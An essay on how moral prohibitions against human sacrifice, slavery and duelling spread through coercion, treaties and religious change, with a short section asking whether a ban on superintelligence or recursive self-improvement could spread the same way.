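# How moral prohibitions spread across societies, and whether a prohibition on dangerous AI could follow

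## What it means for a moral prohibition to spread

A moral prohibition is a shared rule that an act is wrong in itself, which people enforce with blame as well as any legal penalty. Almost every society now has such a rule against human sacrifice, slavery and dueling, although all three were once ordinary in many places and educated, respected people defended them. Historians and social scientists still disagree about how these prohibitions spread from the societies that first adopted them. The question has recently gained practical importance because some scientists and campaigners want a worldwide prohibition on building dangerous AI, and the older cases provide much of the evidence on whether one could spread.

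### The three practices

People in the ancient Mediterranean, China and the Americas sacrificed human beings to gods. The Roman senate outlawed the practice in 97 BC, but in central Mexico it continued until the Spanish conquest of 1519–1521. History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People* describes a debate in Spain a generation later, in which the friar Bartolomé de Las Casas, a former bishop of Chiapas, spoke for five days against a scholar who ranked the peoples of the Americas far below Spaniards. In *The Significance of Human Sacrifice*, a chapter of the defence he wrote around that time, Las Casas reasoned that all nations know by nature that they owe God thanks, that nothing they can give is worth more than a human life, and that people without Christian teaching could therefore conclude that they ought to offer one. He called this an excusable error and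 argued that it gave Spain no just cause for war. The chapter is weak evidence of how Aztec priests reasoned, because Las Casas was an outsider pleading for the accused, but it is better evidence that a learned bishop could find human sacrifice reasonable in people who lacked the faith.

Slavery had many more defenders in print. In *Boswell's Life of Johnson* (1791), James Boswell called slavery "a status, which in all ages God has sanctioned". He thought abolishing the slave trade would rob the planters and be cruel to Africans, because he believed the trade saved them from massacre at home. He also printed the opposite case, which the writer Samuel Johnson had dictated to him on behalf of Joseph Knight, who was suing for his freedom in Scotland. The court freed Knight, though four judges dissented. Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in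 1833. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to ban slavery, in 1888, and Mauritania was the last in the world, in 1981.

Samuel Johnson opposed slavery but defended duelling. He argued that society would cast out a man who put up with an insult, so a man who fought over one was acting in self-defence. Two British cabinet ministers, Castlereagh and Canning, fought a duel in 1809 over the conduct of the war against Napoleon, and the Duke of Wellington, while prime minister, fought Lord Winchilsea in 1829. According to History of Parliament's *A 'new Canterbury Tale'* (2025), the campaign against duelling peaked in the 1840s. An Association for the Discouragement of Duelling, which included many members of Parliament, formed in 1842, and new army rules set strict penalties for officers in 1844. The historian Marc Mulholland recounts that England's last fatal duel, in October 1852, was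 between two French refugees. Within about ten years, the magazine *Punch* was describing the duel as "detested as a vulgar vice", a phrase that *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017) quotes as an example of Victorian complacency about duelling.

### Starting and spreading

A moral prohibition is one kind of norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. These actors are members of a group who hold one another to the standard, and they can be states as well as people. Calling behaviour appropriate is a judgement about what people should do. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023) separates beliefs of this kind from beliefs about what most people do, and only beliefs about what people should do give grounds for condemning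 anything. John Danaher's essay *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020) adds enforcement, describing moral rules as those that a society shares and uses as standards for criticising and punishing conduct. A speed limit that everyone breaks without embarrassment is therefore a law but not a moral prohibition. Likewise, the law in Wellington's England treated killing a man in a duel as murder, but a gentleman who refused to fight risked disgrace.

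Norms can be observed indirectly, because people who break one, or expect blame for breaking it, tend to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which went to some trouble in the 1990s to justify its land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to do so without an emerging norm against the mines. By the same test, Boswell's long protest against abolition suggests that a norm against slavery already had some force in Britain in 1791.

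A prohibition originates when it first appears in some society and spreads when other societies adopt it, and the causes can be quite different. Women's suffrage, a right rather than a prohibition, provides the clearest numbers. Finnemore and Sikkink report that after the Seneca Falls convention in New York State in 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote, and that before 1930 no country did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, and countries now adopted the rule with no domestic pressure at all. Explaining exactly why New Zealanders, among the first, came to think that women should vote would therefore leave most of the later adoptions unexplained.

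### Law, practice, belief and punishment

When people say a prohibition has spread to a country, they may mean that the state has made it law, that people have stopped the practice, that people believe the practice is wrong, or that they are willing to punish those who continue it. These changes can happen at very different speeds, and Mauritania is the standard example.

*Visit to Mauritania* (Obokata, 2023), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on slavery, describes several bans on slavery by Mauritania's governments. A 1981 order outlawed slavery without making it a crime, and put more weight on compensating owners than on repairing the harm to the people they had enslaved. A 2007 act made slavery a crime punishable by five to ten years in prison. A 2012 constitutional amendment classed it as a crime against humanity, and a 2015 act raised the sentence to between ten and twenty years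 and gave a legal basis for special anti-slavery courts.

Practice has changed much less. Tomoya Obokata, who visited Mauritania in May 2022, found that slavery by descent persisted, as outright ownership among the Haratine, the descendants of enslaved Black communities, and as caste among the Soninke and other groups. *Global Findings* (2023), by the anti-slavery organisation Walk Free, estimates that 32 in every 1,000 people in Mauritania are in modern slavery, the third-highest rate in the world after North Korea and Eritrea. That measure includes forced labour and forced marriage, so the figure is not a count of hereditary slaves.

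Religious beliefs about slavery are divided. The country's most authoritative council of Islamic scholars has ruled that slavery is incompatible with Islam. Yet many Haratine repeated to Obokata a saying that keeps people in slavery: "Paradise is under your master's foot." Some did not learn that slavery was illegal until their masters sent them away to hide from investigators.

Willingness to punish lags furthest. Obokata reports that, until recently, prison terms under the 2015 act ran from six months to two years, despite a legal minimum of ten years. The authorities often reclassified complaints as lesser offences, such as unpaid wages. Community leaders, who were usually closer to the masters, settled others out of court. There are signs of change. Courts decided 51 slavery and trafficking cases between August 2022 and March 2023, and one court sentenced two offenders to twenty years,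 though neither was present to serve the sentence.

The state has also punished people who report slavery. In February 2026, members of the Initiative for the Resurgence of the Abolitionist Movement (IRA) publicised the alleged enslavement of an 11-year-old girl in the capital. ProtectDefenders.eu's *Repression for those acting against slavery and racial discrimination* lists a series of arrests of activists afterwards. On August 13, a court sentenced three IRA officials to four years each, double the longest term in the range Obokata gives for slaveholders. CRIDEM's *Mauritanie : trois militants des droits de l'Homme membres de l'IRA condamnés*, a Mauritanian news report, traces their case to the group's report of a suspected case of slavery that February. Ten days after the sentencing, Mauritania's human rights commission said that ending slavery would take more than legislation, as Sahara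 Media's *حقوق الإنسان* (2026) reported.

A historian who goes by statutes will therefore date the end of slavery in Mauritania to 1981, while one who goes by convictions cannot yet give a date. Some disagreements about what spread a prohibition probably arise because one side is explaining laws and the other is explaining conduct. Belief is the hardest of the four to measure, because people misjudge what their neighbours think and often hide their own views to fit in. Gelfand and colleagues link both tendencies to the persistence of norms and to changes in them. A practice can look well supported even when many of the people who keep it up privately dislike it.

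### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink's article also gives the usual description of how a norm spreads from a few advocates to nearly every state. They call this process a life cycle. In the first stage, emergence, individuals with strong views about proper conduct try to persuade governments, usually through an organisation. Such people are called norm entrepreneurs, and those who campaign to have an accepted practice condemned are called moral entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose life was changed by his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects the wounded and those who treat them. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea to norm entrepreneurs because they often sacrifice more than they could hope to gain, as did the suffragettes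 who broke windows, went on hunger strike and refused to pay taxes.

If enough governments adopt the norm, a norm cascade follows, in which each adoption makes the next more likely. States that already hold the norm use praise, shame and sometimes sanctions to press the others to adopt it, with help from international organisations and campaign networks. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that late adopters have different motives from early ones. Late adopters want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge their own rulers by what other countries say about them. They also want to show that they belong to a certain group of states, and their leaders want to be well regarded and to think well of themselves. A government with these motives can adopt the norm without being convinced by the original argument for it.

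The last stage is internalisation, when states and people take the norm for granted. They follow it mostly out of habit and because professions teach it to their members, as armies teach soldiers the laws of war. Few people today discuss whether slavery is useful, which is a sign that the norm against it has reached this stage.

By their estimate, a norm rarely moves from emergence to cascade before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty states was roughly a third in 1930. By May 1997, about sixty states, again near a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Which states adopt the norm also matters. A critical state is one without which the norm's purpose would fail, so for land mines it had to be a country that made or used them. Britain and France, both producers, agreed to support the ban in mid-1997. The cascade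 went ahead even though the United States refused.

Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third figure a tentative hypothesis and concede that no theory yet explained why tipping happens or predicted when it would. The figure rests on two cases, both successes, and a threshold is easy to find after adoption has accelerated. Many norms never reach a tipping point. Temperance campaigners, many of whom also fought slavery and demanded votes for women, built a powerful international movement against alcohol, but their norm never reached one. The life cycle model also measures spread by state adoptions, which are mostly laws and treaties, and a practice can continue after a state bans it, as slavery did in Mauritania.

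### Five explanations

The life cycle describes a pattern of adoption and attributes it mainly to campaigners and imitation, though others would explain it differently. Coercion spreads a prohibition through conquest, threats, sanctions or conditions on something a society wants. Where coercion was the main cause, the law should have changed well before belief. Religion can spread a prohibition through conversion, as new believers adopt all of a faith's prohibitions. In elite emulation, people or states adopt a rule because others of higher standing follow it, so the practice dies out from the top down. On the campaigners' account, moral entrepreneurs change what the public will tolerate, and legislatures follow. The view that gives moral argument the smallest role is that societies condemn a practice once giving it up requires little sacrifice, and that the argument serves mainly to justify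 what they would have done anyway.

A single history can show several of these at work, so the dispute is largely about weight.

### What a prohibition on dangerous AI would forbid

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. The methods for keeping it under control are still imperfect.

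Proposals to prohibit dangerous AI differ over which act to forbid. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. Other proposals would forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Still others would let developers continue training more powerful models, but only after proving that they could control the result.

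Bans on superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and training without proof of control would make different moral rules. No one has yet produced superintelligence, so there would be no offenders to blame until the ban had already failed. Recursive self-improvement is hard to separate from what AI companies already do every day, so a rule against it would need a line that ordinary people could recognise someone crossing. Training an AI without proof that it can be controlled looks more like driving without a licence, which most people regard as breaking a regulation. A rule against it would become a moral prohibition only if people came to see such training as wrong in itself, whether or not it caused harm.

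Whichever act a prohibition on dangerous AI banned, the critical states would be those able to build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Even a hundred signatures from countries that cannot build it would achieve little, much as promises to give up land mines achieved little when they came from countries that had none.

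## Prohibitions imposed by conquerors, navies and treaties

Countries that profit from a practice rarely give it up because others ask them to, but a stronger power can leave them little choice. Coercion is therefore the most direct explanation of how a prohibition reaches a society that did not originate it, since nobody there needs to have changed their mind. The case for coercion rests largely on timing. In several places where years of argument had achieved very little, people stopped sacrificing humans or importing slaves soon after a foreign army or navy arrived.

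### Human sacrifice under foreign rule

Julius Caesar, who conquered Gaul in the 50s BC, wrote that its people burned victims alive inside huge wicker figures and that priests called druids took charge of the sacrifices. Rome took about a century to suppress the druids in Gaul. According to the biographer Suetonius, the emperor Augustus barred Roman citizens from the druids' religion, and Claudius, emperor from AD 41 to 54, abolished it among the Gauls. The geographer Pomponius Mela, writing in Claudius's time, reported that Gauls still drew a little blood from people they led to the altar. In Britain, a Roman army crossed to the island of Anglesey in about AD 60 and cut down groves where, according to the historian Tacitus, the druids had drenched their altars with the blood of captives.

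Rome also had political reasons to suppress the druids. They judged disputes and taught the sons of nobles, which made them rivals to Roman officials, and Anglesey sheltered people who had fled Roman rule. The Romans themselves had buried two Gauls and two Greeks alive in Rome less than twenty years before the senate banned human sacrifice in 97 BC. Almost all the written evidence comes from the conquerors' side, so some of the stories about Gaul are probably exaggerated.

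In central Mexico, public sacrifice ended much faster. It was a state ceremony that depended on temples, priests and war captives, and the Spanish conquest soon ended all three. Franciscan friars began pulling down temples in 1525, and in 1539 the first bishop of Mexico had a nobleman of Texcoco burned at the stake for urging people to reject Christianity. It is harder to establish whether sacrifices continued in secret. Friars in Yucatán collected many confessions to human sacrifice in 1562, but they used torture to get them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who argued against Las Casas in the Spanish debate, held that rescuing the victims helped to justify the conquest. Yet Hernán Cortés had gone to Mexico for gold and land, and Spain kept the country for almost three centuries after the public sacrifices ended.

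Sacrifice lasted longer in the Andes, continuing for decades after the Inca Empire fell. *Did human sacrifice drive complex societies* (Spinney, 2018) describes how a European miner in highland Bolivia found a ten-year-old girl in 1598, still alive three days after people had walled her up in a funerary tower. About twenty years later, a boy escaped from local chiefs who were trying to bury him alive and took refuge in a Spanish community in Peru.

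The Khonds, who farmed the hills of Orissa in eastern India, sacrificed victims called meriahs to the earth goddess in the hope of good crops. East India Company officers learned of this in the 1830s, while they were fighting a local ruler over unpaid tribute. The Company generally left Indian rituals alone, but according to Gibbins's *Human sacrifice in the Rumpa rebellion in India 1879-80*, the meriah sacrifice became a target of evangelical zeal, and a special agency worked to end it between 1837 and 1854. The Spectator, reviewing a memoir by the agent John Campbell in 1863, called the method a mixture of persuasion and authority. Campbell was willing to use threats and force, but these had limited effect in jungle-covered hills with no police. The agents took oaths from chiefs and removed about 1,500 intended victims.

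The agency did not end the sacrifices. The British Library's *Papers on the subject of the abolition of the Special Agency* include extracts from the diary of an assistant agent who was still recording the number of sacrifices in early 1855. Gibbins finds evidence of the practice in a rebellion of 1879–80, and anthropologists heard rumours of it well into the twentieth century. The humanitarian motive seems more genuine here than in Mexico, though the campaign also extended British authority into hills the Company had never governed.

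In West Africa, the kings of Dahomey killed captives and convicts at yearly ceremonies in honour of royal ancestors. From the 1840s to the 1860s, British envoys urged them to stop, but the killings continued. French troops took the capital in November 1892 and King Behanzin surrendered in January 1894, which left no independent king to hold the sacrifices. In the kingdom of Benin, in what is now Nigeria, conquest ended the royal sacrifices within weeks. A British force of about 1,200 men captured Benin City in February 1897 and sent the king into exile.

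Both invaders cited the sacrifices, and both had other aims. France was fighting for control of the coast. Benin's soldiers had killed most of a British party in January 1897, but the party's leader, James Phillips, had already asked London for permission to depose the king. Phillips complained that the king was obstructing trade and suggested that ivory from the palace would cover the cost of removing him. The troops who took the city carried off thousands of brass plaques and carvings.

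The conquerors' mixed motives discredit their account of themselves, but not the claim that force ended human sacrifice. Dahomey's kings had heard the moral argument against it for decades and had continued the sacrifices. Force worked fastest where a royal court held the sacrifices, because removing the ruler ended them. Where villagers or local chiefs performed them, as in the Andes and Orissa, they continued for decades after the conquest. Many other societies gave up human sacrifice without being conquered, so force cannot be the whole explanation.

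### Treaties, courts and patrols against the slave trade

The British campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a better test, because its targets were mostly states that Britain did not rule and historians can count the results. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, after a long campaign at home. Blackburn points out in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had secured Britain's supremacy at sea. At first Britain simply seized foreign slave ships. It was at war with Napoleon and claimed a wartime right to search neutral vessels, which naval captains also used against slavers. Figures compiled by the legal scholar Martinez (2008) add up to 180 cases in British vice-admiralty courts between 1807 and 1817. In no year did these cases cover more than a fifth of the known slave voyages.

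Peace removed the legal basis for the searches. In December 1817, a British court ruled in the case of a French ship, *Le Louis*, that the navy could not search a foreign vessel in peacetime unless it was a pirate or a treaty with its government allowed the search. Other governments already suspected Britain of using the humanitarian cause as a cover for dominating maritime commerce. They had some grounds for this. Martinez notes that British West Indian planters, the strongest opponents of the 1807 ban, soon supported action against foreign slavers because rival colonies could still import labour and theirs could not.

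Britain therefore sought treaties, starting with Portugal, which could hardly refuse. The Portuguese court had fled from Napoleon to Rio de Janeiro in 1807–8 under the protection of the British navy, and it depended on British troops to free Portugal. Leslie Bethell's *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)* describes the concessions that followed. In 1810 Portugal promised to abolish its slave trade gradually. In January 1815 it banned the trade north of the equator, and in 1817 it let the British navy stop and search Portuguese ships suspected of breaking that ban. Britain paid £300,000 for ships it had seized illegally and cancelled the unpaid three-quarters of a £600,000 loan. Spain agreed in 1817 to permit searches and to end its trade by 1820, in return for £400,000.

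These payments were more like purchases than threats, which suggests that Britain could achieve little by threats alone against an established European state. In 1814 France turned down offers of both cash and a West Indian island. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary who had to conduct these negotiations, privately doubted the whole policy and wrote that "morals were never well taught by the sword."

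The treaties also set up courts of mixed commission, in which judges from Britain and the other country tried captured ships together and drew lots for an arbitrator when they disagreed. Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues calculate in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (2014) that these courts condemned 567 vessels and declared 84,700 Africans free. The courts in Sierra Leone handled nearly four-fifths of these people, the court in Havana 12,200 and the court in Rio de Janeiro 5,800. The courts in Kingston, New York, Cape Town and Paramaribo freed nobody. Britain's own admiralty courts freed another 75,600 people.

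Liberated Africans often gained only limited freedom. Almost all of the 31,000 who left Sierra Leone and St Helena by sea between 1840 and 1862 went to Jamaica, British Guiana or Trinidad, where sugar planters had lobbied for workers. Some of those freed elsewhere ended up in conditions much like slavery.

The squadron that caught the ships grew slowly. At its peak in the 1840s and 1850s, it had up to 36 vessels and more than 4,000 men off West Africa and took up a large share of the naval budget, according to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*. The navy also attacked the trade on land. Sullivan's timeline in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade* includes an assault on the slave pens at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, in 1849 and the capture of Lagos in 1851. Britain annexed Lagos ten years later.

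The patrols stopped only a small part of the trade. Domingues da Silva and colleagues count about 9,000 voyages after 1807 that carried slaves from Africa to the Americas or tried to. All the navies together detained fewer than a quarter of them. These detentions took about 181,000 captives from the slavers, while 2.8 million people landed in the Americas as slaves, so the patrols diverted about 6 percent of the combined total.

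That figure slightly understates the navies' effect. The trade to Cuba was legal until 1820 and the trade to Brazil until 1830, and Domingues da Silva and colleagues note that leaving out the legal trade would double the share captured. Two-thirds of the captured ships carried no slaves, and seizing an empty ship could prevent a voyage without adding to the count of people freed. Even so, slavers who could expect to deliver most of their captives had little reason to stop.

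The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan reached a similar conclusion from new archival data. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises their study, British patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people but reduced the slave trade only modestly. The large fall came when Brazil, the biggest remaining market, enforced its own ban.

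### Brazil in 1850

Britain had been pressing Brazil to ban slave imports since it declared independence from Portugal in 1822. The new government badly wanted international recognition, partly so that it could borrow abroad, and the British foreign secretary, George Canning, saw that this put Brazil "at our mercy". In a treaty of November 1826, Brazil agreed to make all slave imports illegal from March 1830 in return for recognition and British support. Robert Gordon, the diplomat who negotiated the treaty, admitted that it went against the wishes of the whole country.

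Brazil passed a law of its own in November 1831, and officials soon gave up enforcing it. Brazilians describe it as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see", a phrase for something done only for show. Coffee planters wanted more labour, and traders illegally landed more than 750,000 Africans in Brazil between 1831 and 1850.

After Brazil revoked the treaty, Britain passed the Aberdeen Act of 1845, which treated Brazilian slavers as pirates and allowed British courts to try them without a Brazilian judge. Slave imports still rose, to a peak of 60,000 in 1848. In 1850 Lord Palmerston, now foreign secretary, sent warships into Brazilian waters and harbours to seize slave ships, in open violation of Brazil's sovereignty. In July, British warships and a Brazilian fort exchanged fire at Paranaguá. Brazil's foreign minister, Paulino Soares de Sousa, argued that the country could not go on resisting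 because the alternatives were endless clashes, a blockade or war. Brazil passed a new law against the trade on September 4, and this time officials enforced it. Imports fell to 3,278 in 1851 and to fewer than 1,000 in 1852, and the last known attempt to land slaves was in 1855.

In Brazil, law and conduct changed before belief did, as we would expect under coercion. Bethell's *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* finds individual critics of slavery in these decades, but no organised abolitionist movement and no popular campaign against the slave trade. In 1852 the Brazilian parliament rejected a bill to free slaves gradually, and slavery itself lasted until 1888.

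Historians disagree about how much the British navy did to end the slave trade to Brazil. Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure ended it. Others have since pointed to slaveholders' fear of revolt and of yellow fever, which many associated with the slave ships. Graden (2010) argues in *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* that fear of revolt helped end the trade. In January 1835, about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, rose in the city of Salvador. Within months the provincial assembly asked the national legislature to stop the trade for the sake of public safety. In 1848 police in the far south uncovered a plot that they believed involved some 1,500 slaves. Graden adds that the sight of British warships on the coast encouraged slaves to resist, so the two pressures strengthened each other.

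Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, questions these arguments and agrees with Bethell that British pressure was central, but gives more weight to Brazil's leaders and political system. In a later work that Graden quotes, Needell asked how frightened slaveholders could have been when they were buying Africans so eagerly. Graden replies that planters needed workers and put immediate profit ahead of future danger, and that some hurried to buy because they expected the British to cut off the supply. This explains why frightened people kept buying, but it makes fear a poor explanation of why they stopped in 1850. Brazilians had feared revolt for fifteen years while imports grew, and imports then collapsed within about a year of the port raids.

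The raids would probably have failed twenty years earlier, though. Bethell points out that by 1850 the Brazilian government had the authority and resources to overrule the slave owners, probably for the first time since independence. A temporary glut of slaves on the market made this easier. *Commenders in the illegal trafficking of africans in Rio de Janeiro (1850-1852)* examines the prosecution of two farmers over a slave landing in November 1850, and concludes that the end of the trade remained uncertain for the first two years after the law passed. Brazil's experience suggests that foreign coercion works only on a government that is too weak to resist it but can still make its own citizens comply.

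### Ethiopia and the League of Nations

A group of states can also make a prohibition a condition of membership. Ethiopia, which Europeans then called Abyssinia, sought admission to the League of Nations in 1923, while slavery was still widespread there. Hansard (1923), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that a member of Parliament had already asked in July whether the government would propose Ethiopia for membership so that the League could press it to end slavery. The prime minister's answer was to wait and see.

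League members eventually required Ethiopia to sign a declaration promising to try to suppress slavery and the slave trade completely, as a later British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, explained in Hansard. The Library of Congress' *Abolition of Slavery in Ethiopia* (2012) adds that Ethiopia had ten years to phase slavery out. The regent, Ras Tafari, later Emperor Haile Selassie, issued a new anti-slavery law on September 23, and the League voted unanimously to admit Ethiopia five days later. Membership was valuable to an African state in an age of European empires. *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States* quotes the British foreign secretary worrying in private that if Ethiopia got in, there would be no ground for excluding anybody.

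The bargain produced laws much faster than it freed people. Slavery remained legal until August 1942, well past the ten-year limit. EBSCO's *Legal Slavery Ends in Ethiopia* attributes the final abolition to pressure from the League and then from the Allies in the Second World War, and reports that abolition had little immediate effect because enforcement depended on local authorities. When Italy invaded in 1935, it used Ethiopia's failure to keep its promise as a pretext and presented itself as the liberator of the country's slaves.

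Ethiopia's rulers had also made anti-slavery laws long before the League existed. *Abolitionist Decrees in Ethiopia* (Merid and Meckelburg 2024) describes a sixteenth-century edict that punished the sale of Christians with death, and an 1884 treaty with foreign powers that banned selling people of any faith. In 1878 the future emperor Menilek wrote to the rulers of Britain, Italy and Belgium asking for weapons and promising to abolish slavery. In 1889 he issued a decree that formally abolished it but exempted war captives, who had to serve for seven years. Slave raiding grew as his armies conquered the south. This history makes it difficult to treat the 1923 law as purely foreign, and it also shows that Ethiopia's rulers had learned what European governments wanted to hear.

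Recognition and membership lose most of their force as leverage once they are granted. Britain recognised Brazil in the 1820s, and the slave trade to Brazil grew for two decades until Britain resorted to warships. The League had no warships of its own, and members that wanted to hold Ethiopia to its declaration could do little more than ask for reports.

### Who can coerce whom

British pressure succeeded mainly against governments much weaker than Britain. The United States had banned slave imports, but it refused for decades to let British officers search American ships, after searches at sea had helped to cause the War of 1812. Slavers bound for Cuba therefore flew the American flag to avoid being searched. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, when it was at war with its own slaveholding states, and it did so without being forced by the British navy. The Atlantic trade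 was over within about five years.

Strength alone does not determine which rule spreads, either. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon, who commanded the most powerful army in Europe, restored it. Coercion spread abolition across the Atlantic because Britain, which came to dominate the sea, had already adopted it, and coercion cannot explain why Britain did so. The coercing country must also stay committed. By the late 1840s many people in Britain doubted that the naval patrols were worth continuing, and in 1850, the year of the port raids, the House of Commons voted down a motion to end the patrols.

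Palmerston did not believe Brazil had been converted. He said in 1858 that it would behave only as long as Britain kept the Aberdeen Act in reserve, and the Act stayed in force until 1869. Yet the memory of 1850 also influenced Brazil's rulers when they had no direct order. In January 1864, with slavery collapsing in the United States, Emperor Pedro II told his new prime minister to think about the future of slavery in Brazil, so that what had happened over the slave trade would not happen again. He suggested freeing the children of slaves, and in 1871 Brazil passed a law that did so.

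## Prohibitions carried by religious change

A religious prohibition arrives as part of a larger system of belief. Brazil's ban on slave imports, by contrast, came as a single demand from a foreign government, and Brazilians mostly ignored it for twenty years. Converts who give up human sacrifice also learn why God hates it. Priests repeat the reasons, and neighbours punish anyone who returns to the old rites. If prohibitions spread mainly in this way, belief and conduct should change at about the same time, and peoples who did not convert should keep the practice longer. A faith that condemns something today should also have condemned it early in its history. The record on human sacrifice partly fits these expectations, but the record on slavery contradicts the last one.

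### What sacrifice did for the people who ordered it

A new religion has to overcome whatever kept the old practice going. Las Casas thought that people sacrificed humans out of gratitude to God. Many anthropologists have suspected that chiefs and priests did it to frighten the people below them, which is called the social control hypothesis. The evidence for it was mostly anecdotal until Watts, Sheehan and colleagues tested it on 93 traditional cultures in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016). All 93 cultures spoke Austronesian languages, which seafarers carried from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island.

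The team tried to record each culture as it was before colonial rule or conversion to a world religion, and found ritual killing in 40 of the 93. Occasions included epidemics, preparations for war, the death of a chief and the building of a canoe. Chiefs or priests usually ordered the killings, and the victims were usually slaves or captives. Joseph Watts, who led the study, wrote in The Conversation that a Hawaiian who broke a major taboo and could afford a slave could offer the slave's life in place of his own.

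The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* reports that the researchers called a culture egalitarian if nobody inherited wealth or rank, moderately stratified if people inherited them but could rise or fall within a lifetime, and highly stratified if inherited positions were unlikely to change within a generation. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Dark Side of Religion* reports human sacrifice in 5 of the 20 egalitarian cultures (25 percent), 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones (37 percent) and 18 of the 27 highly stratified ones (67 percent).

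These rates cannot show whether sacrifice strengthened inequality or inequality encouraged sacrifice. Relying on them also means treating each culture as independent evidence, although two islands may share a custom only because the same ancestors settled both. Gray and Watts (2017), in *Cultural macroevolution matters*, describe how the team dealt with both problems by using language family trees as a stand-in for the histories of the peoples who spoke the languages. Each culture is the tip of a branch and has sacrifice only, inherited ranks only, both, or neither. A computer program works backwards from the tips to estimate how readily cultures moved from one of these combinations to another.

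The program then compares two models. In the first, a culture's chance of gaining or losing ranks is the same whether or not it sacrifices people, while the second allows the chance to differ. Across 4,200 probable versions of the tree, the evidence favoured the second model. Cultures that practised sacrifice were less likely to lose their inherited ranks and more likely to shift to rigid classes. Gray and Watts claim only that sacrifice helped the elite keep their position, and add that it need not have benefited the whole group.

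Jan Bremmer, a historian of religion, accepted the correlation but doubted that it was causal. He told the Monitor that a yes-or-no coding ignores how often people sacrificed, on what occasions and how. He also said that stratified societies were usually larger, and that small communities are less willing to waste lives. The anthropologist Michael Winkelman suspected that the study had actually measured socially approved killing in general, according to Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order*.

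Other critics object to the language trees, because neighbours copy customs from one another. Gray and Watts reply that simulated language trees keep their shape under realistic amounts of borrowing. This supports the trees more than the study's conclusion, since a chief could copy a rite from the next island without his people learning its language. The study makes it plausible that sacrifice served the powerful, but the order of events is an estimate, since nobody observed the changes.

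### Sacrifice in large states

Peter Turchin, who studies cultural evolution, objected that the Austronesian sample left out every truly large society, since its biggest population was about half a million. He argued that if sacrifice stabilised unequal societies, it should have persisted as they grew into empires. He thought it was a harmful by-product of early kingship, when war leaders set themselves up as gods (quoted in Safranski, *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*).

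Turchin is one of the founders of Seshat, a databank covering more than 400 societies from the past 10,000 years. In its data, human sacrifice was most common in middle-sized societies. *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, by Whitehouse, François and colleagues, reports it in fewer than 10 percent of small-scale societies, in over 80 percent of middle-sized ones such as early kingdoms, and at low levels in very large ones. According to Spinney, the Seshat researchers put the turning point at around 100,000 people. Beyond that size, subjects could more easily desert or disobey, and states divided in this way lost wars to more united rivals that had rejected sacrifice. The winners probably saw rejecting it as obedience to God. Turchin says the people who spread the new religions "basically said, God is repelled by this."

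On this account, religions spread the prohibition, but success in war decided which religions survived. Safranski points out that the Aztecs are an exception, because they ruled at least five million people and sacrificed captives until the Spanish destroyed their empire. Rome already dominated the Mediterranean when its senate banned human sacrifice. Most of history's largest empires were also in Europe, Asia and North Africa, where they could learn from one another and shared a small number of religions, so it is hard to tell whether their size had anything to do with their beliefs.

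Whitehouse and colleagues give religion a smaller role than believers would. They argue that growing societies needed fairer rules to survive, and that new faiths met this need unevenly. In the Niger Delta of Mali and on the lower Mekong, the arrival of Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism increased the traits of the older, harsher kind of rule.

Members of the team retracted a 2019 letter in *Nature* that drew on the same databank, after critics challenged its handling of missing data. The letter was about moralising gods, not sacrifice. The corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, maintains that the main findings hold.

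### China, Hawaii and Iceland

We can learn little from statistics of this kind about how people decided to stop sacrificing humans. People in China, Hawaii and Iceland gave it up without a foreign army forcing them to, and religion played a different role in each case.

Kings of China's Shang dynasty, which fell in about 1046 BC, were buried with large numbers of human victims. The custom declined over the following centuries, and philosophers attacked it. Mozi complained in the fifth century BC that dozens or hundreds of attendants were killed for rulers' funerals, and in the third century BC Xunzi said that killing the living to escort the dead was villainy. The state of Qin banned the practice in 384 BC, and mourners increasingly buried clay and wooden figures, which may have begun as substitutes for people. Yet when the First Emperor, a Qin ruler, died in 210 BC, his son ordered soldiers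 to kill and bury all the concubines who had never given birth. The World of Chinese's *How Ancient Chinese Buried the Living Along With the Dead* (2021) takes this account from the ancient historian Sima Qian, and adds that the custom recurred in most later dynasties despite repeated bans.

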